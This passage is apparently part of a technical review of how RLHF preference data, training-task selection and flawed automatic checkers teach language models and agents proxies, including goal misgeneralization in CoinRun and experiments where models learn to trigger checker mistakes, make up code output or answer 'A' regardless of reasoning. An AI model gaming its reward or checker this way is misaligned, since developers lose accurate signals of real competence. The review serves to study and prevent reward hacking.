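Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. If the raters in the example chose at random in a fifth of pairs, a correct answer would beat an incorrect one 70% of the time instead of 75%. The weight on correctness would fall from 1.10 to 0.85, but the weight on length would not rise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, was often inconsistent across similar prompts. Such inconsistency creates a proxy only if it favours a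 feature the reward model can detect.

Adding raters does not correct an error they all share. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that comparing raters can reveal which features matter if all raters use the relevant features and no irrelevant feature influences everyone. If the same irrelevant feature sways every rater, comparing their choices cannot show that it is irrelevant.

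Raters' errors probably do not explain all of Bharadwaj and colleagues' findings. If the reward models had copied a human taste for jargon, people should have preferred jargon in the edited pairs too. More likely, jargon accompanied something else raters valued in the training pairs, as length accompanied correctness in the example. However, different people judged the two sets of pairs, so their tastes may have differed.

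### Which prompts, answers and raters enter the data

The choice of answers to compare can create a link between jargon and quality. Similarly, if a developer pairs long answers from a strong model with short answers from a weak one, length predicts the winner even when raters ignore it. The hotel experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but the researchers created the link themselves, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real data.

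The prompts and answers also limit what a reward model can learn from a dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how relevant various traits were in three datasets, based on how often the two answers in a comparison differed in each trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, bold and italic text scored 0.60 in general data from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, but 0.02 in PRISM. A reward model trained only on PRISM would get almost no evidence about whether people like bold text. The paper attributes such differences mainly to the subjects the datasets cover. This gap resembles spectrum bias because some kinds of comparison are nearly absent from the data.

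Different groups of raters also prefer different things. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) analyzed seven datasets and found that Reddit users favored jokes and informality, while raters in the PRISM and HH-RLHF datasets disfavored them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful Arena examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance, which is good evidence that these votes affect what a model learns. The differences between datasets are weaker evidence about the raters, because the prompts, answers and instructions also differ. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its 3,603 paid raters in five countries to follow their own opinions, whereas many projects give raters a set of rules.

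Feedback that users volunteer has a missing-label problem, because most users never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Suppose users like 70% of an assistant's answers, whether or not the answers flatter them. They give feedback on 10% of the flattering answers they like and on 5% of all other answers. Positive ratings would make up 82% of the feedback on flattering answers but 70% of the feedback on plain ones. A reward model trained on these clicks would learn to reward flattery, even though users like flattering and plain answers equally often. Lambert notes that some companies use such feedback for training and others only for evaluation. None of these studies compares users who click with those who don't, so the size of this effect is unknown.

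### When length or format is part of what people want

A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer explanation may be more complete. Such features are proxies only if the reason they predict raters' choices doesn't hold in other settings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that structure is not merely a proxy in the case of lists. People favored the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and penalizing structure to correct the models increased their disagreement with people. The theory of tie training assumes that changing an irrelevant feature leaves people's preferences the same, so it can't be used to determine which features are irrelevant.

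*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether length overrides correctness, which avoids having to decide how long an answer should be. For school math problems, it compares an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with the same correct answer padded from about 170 words to about 480. Padding should not change how often the correct answer scores higher. But an older reward model, which was no better than chance on answers of normal length, often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, made the opposite mistake and chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded.

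The objection is weaker for confidence. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that pairwise comparison tends to favor assertive answers. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored an incorrect answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A mistake stated with confidence is more likely to mislead users, even though they may like confident answers.

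## Does the choice of training tasks in reinforcement learning act like spectrum bias?

In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn a proxy even if every reward is correct. This can happen when developers choose only tasks that reward the target and the proxy equally, because the rewards then don't favor the target.

### CoinRun

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program can generate any number of different levels, but every level has the character at the far left, a coin at the far right, and monsters and other obstacles in between. The only reward is for reaching the coin, so "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward.

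In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

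The agents might have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level instead of going right, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the same agent had learned two different proxies.

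An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

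Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further. A little variation is not always enough, though. In a similar game, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers instead let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

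A medical dataset has the same flaw if it leaves out the patients needed to tell two diagnoses apart, such as people with a different disease that causes the same symptom. In CoinRun, the levels with the coin away from the end correspond to these missing patients. This comparison with spectrum bias is an inference, since the CoinRun studies do not use the medical categories. Developers could not have learned whether an agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level by reweighting the original training levels, because levels with the coin elsewhere could not be selected.

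The missing cases can also be later moments in the same task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. In 25-step training episodes, agents almost always had monsters around them. When tested for 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

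If the training tasks fit several goals, the goal an agent learns depends on which features its network learns most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color. They also found that preferences learned from training on one goal persisted after agents were trained on another. Adding the missing cases late in training may therefore not remove a proxy that the agent learned early.

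### Choosing levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare "distinguishing" levels can be before training fails. A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal.

Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that policy. The researchers prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible average.

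Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the policy's score. A program called the adversary selects the levels with the highest regret, and training adjusts the policy to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. If the policy ignores the coin, its regret is high wherever the coin is away from the end, so the adversary keeps selecting those levels. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the smallest possible, its score on any mix of the available levels is within the same tolerance of the best possible score on that mix.

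They tested the idea on three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be for training with ordinary random sampling to avoid the proxy.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
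| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The researchers compared random sampling with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay samples levels at random, keeps those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits those levels to make similar ones. Both methods usually have to estimate regret from the gap between the policy's current score and its best score so far on the level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside simple games.

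In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based versions avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. The other versions failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the policy seldom gets a high score by chance, and its best score so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible score.

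If there are no distinguishing levels, the adversary has nothing to select unless its edits can create some. The method also relies on the reward being correct in these rare levels, which developers may not have thought about when they designed the reward.

### When the answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school math problems into four-option questions whose correct answer was always A, and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

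Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. When it trained on the same questions with shuffled options, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right without shuffling and 82% with it. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone did not determine which models learned the proxy.

Some models could still do the math. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found that on 66% of the test questions, this model's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong one. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

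The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after training with shuffled options. Further training with shuffled options corrected some models, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of these questions. This fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

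The experiment shows that leaving one kind of task out of training can teach a language model a proxy, but it is an extreme case. The researchers did not test how many questions with correct answers other than A would have prevented the problem. In the first stage of training, the models also gave only a letter, without reasoning, which may have made "choose A" easier to learn.

### How training selects tasks by difficulty

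Developers are unlikely to put every correct answer at A, but they often select tasks by difficulty, and a common training method does so automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy answers each task several times. Training encourages or discourages each answer according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the task provides no signal. For a task that the policy solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers has mixed results is

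1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that eight answers to a task include both right and wrong ones, and so give a training signal, is 99% for a task with a 50% pass rate, 57% for a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and about 8% for a pass rate of 1% or 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) made similar calculations for 215,608 math problems, using the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With eight answers each, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 answers each, 17% would give none.

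Learning therefore concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty, but less than these figures imply, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one answer in eight is right, it gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as each right answer in a group that splits evenly. In the same collection of problems, those with pass rates below 10% or above 90% provide 13.9% of the training signal without this division and 24.7% with it. For problems with pass rates between 40% and 60%, the share falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

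Many developers also filter tasks before training. *Act Wisely* (2026) kept only tasks with mixed results in eight attempts. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter that kept tasks with pass rates above zero and at most 80%, or at most 40% for instruction-following tasks. Filtering saves computation and can remove faulty tasks. In *LongZero* (2026), a model wrote its own questions, and those it always got wrong were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values. The effect on accuracy is less consistent. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a filter raised the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them.

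### How reliable are difficulty labels?

A pass rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate, so a difficulty filter based on it selects problems partly at random. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that models cannot learn from certain hard problems even though they occasionally solve them. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 math problems in five runs. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at about a third of the rate for those labeled learnable. But which problems were labeled unlearnable depended heavily on the procedure.

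The researchers started with 292 problems that a model had solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. Following the earlier study's rule, they kept a problem only if the model earned a reward on it in all five training runs, which removed 218 problems and left 74. Requiring a reward in at least one run would have kept 228. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 dropped problems at least once. Earning no reward on a problem during training is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve it.

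Chance could explain much of the difference between the two rules. The model made about 54 attempts at each problem per run. If its pass rate on a problem stayed at 1%, it would have a 58% chance of receiving no reward on that problem in a given run. It would have a 99% chance of receiving no reward in at least one of five runs, but only a 7% chance of receiving none in all five.

The labels also changed when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same model. They defined agreement as the number of problems labeled hard both times, divided by the number labeled hard at least once. Expected agreement was 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 attempts, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. These numbers apply only to this model, threshold and set of problems, because they depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold.

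Unstable labels do not necessarily harm training. In one experiment, a filter that removed about 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed about 28% produced models that differed by less than one point in accuracy, although the experiment was not sensitive enough to show that the filters were equally good. Random errors in the labels, like raters' random mistakes, should not create a proxy.

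### Can difficulty filtering create a proxy?

Difficulty filtering could create a proxy if it removed the tasks on which the proxy fails. Suppose a rule of thumb works for 80% of a set of math problems, and the other 20% need full reasoning. The policy nearly always uses the rule but often makes mistakes applying it, so it succeeds in 60% of its attempts at problems that fit the rule and 1% of its attempts at the others. A filter that keeps problems with both successes and failures in eight attempts would keep 98% of those that fit the rule but only 8% of the others. Problems on which the rule fails would fall from 20% of the tasks to about 2%.

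The same filter can also do the opposite and raise the share of problems that expose the rule. Suppose the policy now solves the problems that fit the rule 99% of the time and the problems that expose it 30% of the time. The filter would keep 8% of the first group and 94% of the second, so problems that expose the rule would make up 75% of the training set. The filter would work much like the regret-based methods. Its effect depends on whether the policy already solves the problems that expose the rule some of the time. If developers apply the filter only once, before training, it could permanently remove problems that the policy would later have learned to solve.

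Most of the related evidence concerns the hard tasks that filters remove, and it suggests that removing these tasks may keep models from learning some proxies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained math models separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Medium problems helped most, and a mixture of easy and medium problems worked better than the full dataset. When the researchers trained on one problem at a time, some hard problems helped, but many lowered the model's performance, sometimes below its level before training. The model often earned rewards on the harmful problems with answers that lacked valid reasoning. For one geometry problem, it wrote only "40", which was correct. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes like this, so it can teach a model to skip the reasoning.

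*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) found that short correct answers to hard problems are often uncertain guesses that still earn full reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier problems in training can make a model less likely to exploit a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models cheat more often as games get harder, but it tested models after training, so it is not evidence about how the choice of training tasks affects cheating.

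*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning often generalizes better than training on example answers mainly because it focuses on medium-difficulty examples. If so, selecting examples of medium difficulty would usually help a model learn the target.

None of these studies compares training with and without a difficulty filter on tasks where a known proxy fails, so they provide no direct evidence that such filters make models learn proxies. Higher benchmark accuracy cannot show whether a filter has this effect, because the proxy may also work on the benchmark. Researchers could test for it by adapting the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They could put the correct answer at A in most but not all questions, train one model on every question and another on a filtered set, and compare how often each wrongly chooses A.

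## Do automatic checkers in reinforcement learning bring back verification bias?

Every reward was correct in the CoinRun and "always A" experiments, but in ordinary training, the checker that decides which answers earn reward can be wrong. Some checkers compare the final answer with an answer key, some run a program against tests, and some are language models that judge the answer. The checker is the reference standard, so the verification biases of medical studies could also occur here. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its mistakes. The review does not use the medical categories, so matching its findings to them is an inference.

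### Training only on checkable tasks

Most reinforcement learning of this kind covers math and programming. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) explains that each new subject needs its own checker, and that nobody can write rules to recognize every acceptable answer in free prose. The tasks also come from few sources. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million training items and attributed more than 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. Most of the datasets it examined were variants of the same material.

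Training only on tasks that a checker can score resembles partial verification, in which a study keeps only the patients who got the reference standard. But in medicine, the index test's result influences which patients get the reference standard. In reinforcement learning, a visible property of the task determines whether it is included before the policy answers, and the checker then scores every answer to the included tasks. By the selection formula, selecting on a property in the model's input does not change the correct rule for the tasks that remain. The policy gets no evidence about the excluded tasks, just as the CoinRun agents got none about coins in other places.

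Such a gap could still lead a model to learn a proxy. Suppose every training task has one short correct answer, because the checker needs an answer to compare against. A policy that always commits to a definite answer loses no reward in training, even if the best response to some questions outside training is that the facts do not settle the matter. Gupta and Joshi reviewed errors in rewards, not gaps in the tasks, so their findings do not show how common this is.

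Yu and colleagues tried to extend training to questions with free-form answers. Their method still needs a reference answer, but no rules for recognizing when a response matches it. After the policy has reasoned about a question, the method replaces its final answer with the reference answer and measures the average probability that the policy assigns to each of its tokens. It then subtracts the same measurement made without the reasoning, so that the policy gets no credit for answers that were already likely. Llama 3.1-8B trained this way on non-mathematical questions averaged 48.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 44.4% when trained with a rule-based checker. The method can't be used on tasks for which nobody can supply a reference answer.

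### How often checkers are wrong

Answer checkers often reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open model. GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth and closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows each checker's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepted.

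| Checker | Math, average of four datasets | General science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 35% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 47% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 58% |

The answers these checkers accepted were correct 98% to 100% of the time. Most of their errors came from answers in an unexpected form. For example, a checker rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key gave it as π/4. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly.

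Software tests usually err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' measured success rates by up to 29%. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too much, although some mostly reject.

A checker's errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge answers to math, knowledge and reasoning problems without an answer key. The researchers ranked the problems by difficulty, based on how often the same models solved them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge often solves the problem itself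 and compares the results. On hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of the false rejections they examined.

This matches what Kohn and colleagues expect in medicine, where mild cases are hard for both the index test and the reference standard. It also means such a judge would give the weakest signal on the hardest tasks. But the figures do not carry over directly to ordinary math training, because a checker with an answer key does not have to solve the problem.

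### When errors depend only on correctness

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a perfect checker, the difference is 1. The same quantity appears in medicine as Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

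For example, let a be 10% and b be 30%, and suppose the policy gets 50 of 100 answers right. The checker rewards 35 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones, so the overall average reward is 0.4. Correct answers earn 0.7 on average, which is 0.3 above the overall average, and wrong ones earn 0.1, which is 0.3 below it. With a perfect checker, each group would be 0.5 away from the overall average. The learning signal is therefore 60% of its full size, but it still favors correct answers.

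GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the figure slightly, to 61% of the signal's full size in this example. On a task that the policy solves only 10% of the time, it would be 49%, because the checker accepts some of the many wrong answers, which adds to the variation in rewards.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how checker errors affect a whole training run. In its model, a policy with some chance of finding a correct answer eventually learns to give it if 1 − a − b is positive. If the value is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. As long as the value is positive, errors slow training without changing where it ends. At 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as much computation. The researchers also trained a small model to write Python programs while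 adding random errors to its rewards. Accuracy rose when the value was positive and fell when it was negative.

In practice, random errors can also lower the accuracy a policy reaches, because developers stop training at some point. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues set the value to 0.3, the final score fell from 20.8 without errors to 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances. False acceptances lowered the score somewhat more, although the formula treats the two kinds of error alike.

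Errors also harm some models more than others. The review cites an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers 1 − a − b to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a math benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

A rise in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a checker works, because accuracy can rise even when the rewards carry no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the benchmark's questions.

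### When errors depend on features of the answer

The formula can fail badly when a checker's mistakes depend on something the policy can put into its answers. Suppose a policy gets half its answers right, and one answer in ten, right or wrong, contains a particular word. The checker accepts every correct answer and every answer with that word. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so 1 − a − b is 0.9 and the checker looks nearly perfect. But answers with the word always earn reward, while answers without it earn reward only half the time, so training favors the word. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts all wrong answers, so a is 100%, the learning signal is zero, and the policy stops improving.

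The outcome can be worse if the word accompanies a bad habit. Suppose the answers with the word are guesses and always wrong. Of 100 answers, 10 contain the word, 45 of the others are right, and 45 are wrong. The checker accepts the 10 with the word, out of 55 wrong answers, so a is 18% and 1 − a − b is 0.82. If the errors were random, the policy would just learn a little more slowly. Here, it can also get more reward by using the word more often. If that is easier to learn than answering correctly, accuracy falls towards zero.

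In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated these outcomes by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models got about 20% and 16% of the sums right, respectively. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

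| How the checker erred | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
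| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did much less harm than false acceptances that the policy could learn to trigger. The effects of learning to use "Certainly" and "python" differed because of the habits that came with each word. A model that learned to use "Certainly" put it before reasoning that was mostly sound. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run, made up the output, and ended up less accurate than before training.

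To find out what decides the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. They recorded how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. When the phrase was common and answers containing it were worse, accuracy tended to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers, made the model repeat the instructions instead of answering, and it got 2% of its sums right. Answers containing "Let me verify" were about equally bad, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of answers. After training with this reward, the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89%. When answers containing the rewarded phrase were better than average, accuracy usually stalled partway.

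The results also depended on how often the checker accepted answers containing "python". When it accepted them only half the time, the models did not exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with an error-free checker. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy did not collapse completely. One possible reason is that once a model gets most of its sums right, it earns more reward by calculating than by using a word that sometimes fails.

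The average error rate predicted these results poorly. The researchers changed the rule that accepted answers close to the true value so that it accepted only those on one side of it. This reduced the number of wrong answers the checker accepted at the start but made final accuracy worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English. At first it rejected almost everything, so 1 − a − b was close to zero. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models learned the target after a delay, but they also learned a proxy that was useful only because of the checker's mistake.

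The biggest difference from medicine is that a policy adapts to its checker, whereas patients do not adapt to a test. A doctor's tendency to miss certain cases of appendicitis does not make those cases more common, so the error rates from a good study remain valid for similar children. A policy's answers change during training, so error rates measured on early answers may not hold for later ones. In the experiment that rewarded nearly correct answers, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

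A checker's error rate may change even if the policy is not exploiting anything. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models argued consistently from a false step. A judge could therefore become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi regard this as a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key, because the evidence was collected outside training, from judges without a key.

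Egashira and colleagues chose errors that were easy to control, and real checkers can be less exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied wrong solutions that a real suite of software tests accepted. They report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and that these false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. A checker's mistake seems to teach a proxy when the policy produces the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so rewarding the word had no effect.

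### Different checkers for different answers

In medicine, differential verification occurs when patients who test positive are checked against a different reference standard from those who test negative. Something similar happens when developers check math with an answer key, programs with tests and prose with a language model. This mixture may do less harm than it seems to, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same task. A lenient essay judge therefore does not by itself make essays more rewarding than math. The policy would still learn faster in subjects where the checker separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

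Using different checkers for answers to the same task can directly favor one kind of answer. Huang and colleagues built a math checker that applied rules first and consulted a language model only when the rules rejected an answer. It recognized about 96% of correct answers, compared with 93% for the rules alone. A policy trained with it averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

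Differential verification was useful here because the second check mainly accepted correct answers that the first had rejected. But a more lenient language model also rechecks nearly every wrong answer, so any feature that makes it more likely to accept an answer can earn reward. Policies can also learn to exploit such judges, as Huang and colleagues found with some of the models they tested.

### When the policy's own votes supply the answer key

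Incorporation bias arises when the index test helps decide the diagnosis it is judged against. Some training methods deliberately do the equivalent because they have no answer key. The policy answers each question several times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. In ten attempts, the policy answers 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The method rewards only the three 15s. The correct answer earns nothing, so b is 100%. Three of the nine wrong answers earn reward, so a is 33%, and 1 − a − b is −0.33. Training therefore pushes the policy away from 12 and towards 15.

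Even so, six of the ten rewards are right, because the method correctly rejects the other six answers. Rewards can therefore be much more accurate than the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This advantage disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. If it later answers 15 nine times and the correct 12 only once, all ten rewards are wrong.

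When the majority answer is right, the same method pushes the policy towards it, so the method can work well at first or on small sets of problems. In one study in the review, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in a longer run elsewhere, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

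A circular medical study misreports how good a test is. Circular rewards also misreport how good a policy is, because agreement with the majority of its own answers looks like progress. In addition, they make the policy more likely to repeat its most common mistakes. Taking more votes from the same policy would not correct a mistake that it usually makes.

### Learning only from failed checks

Many checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for answers from the model Qwen3-4B before training.

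| Check | Failed answers that were wrong | Passed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public software tests, three benchmarks | 100% | 21% to 65% | 88% to 91% |
| Format and consistency rules for logic puzzles | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| The model looking for errors in its own math answers | 96% | 46% | 13% |

Ordinary training treats every answer that passes the checker as correct, much as some developers of medical models label every untested patient healthy. Xu and colleagues' method treats passing answers as unlabeled and learns only from failures. The policy answers each task 16 times, and training lowers the probability of the answers that failed without directly raising the probability of those that passed.

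Learning only from failures tells the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead, so the method limits each correction in two ways. If r is the probability of a failed answer under the current policy, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, the strength of the correction is proportional to

(share of the 16 answers that passed) × 2 / (1 + r^−β)

Here β controls how quickly the correction fades. Suppose β is 1 and 4 of the 16 answers passed. If the policy is as likely as the reference model to give a failed answer, r is 1 and the strength is 0.25 × 1, or 0.25. Once the policy is only a ninth as likely as the reference model to give that answer, the strength falls to 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. If all 16 answers failed, the strength is zero, because the policy produced no alternative that might be better.

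Xu and colleagues compared methods by the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after the new method. The new method's gains also carried over to three other programming benchmarks, where a model trained on one set of problems averaged 29.5%. With GRPO, it averaged 23.3%, slightly less than before training.

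The new method helps much less when the model gets only one attempt. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 25.0% to 37.2%, while the new method raised it only to 26.9%. With 512 attempts, the new method solved 67.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 51.1% before training and 48.5% after GRPO. It seems to preserve a wider range of solutions but do little to make the policy produce the right one first. Its advantage was also smaller in math, where the check caught few wrong answers.

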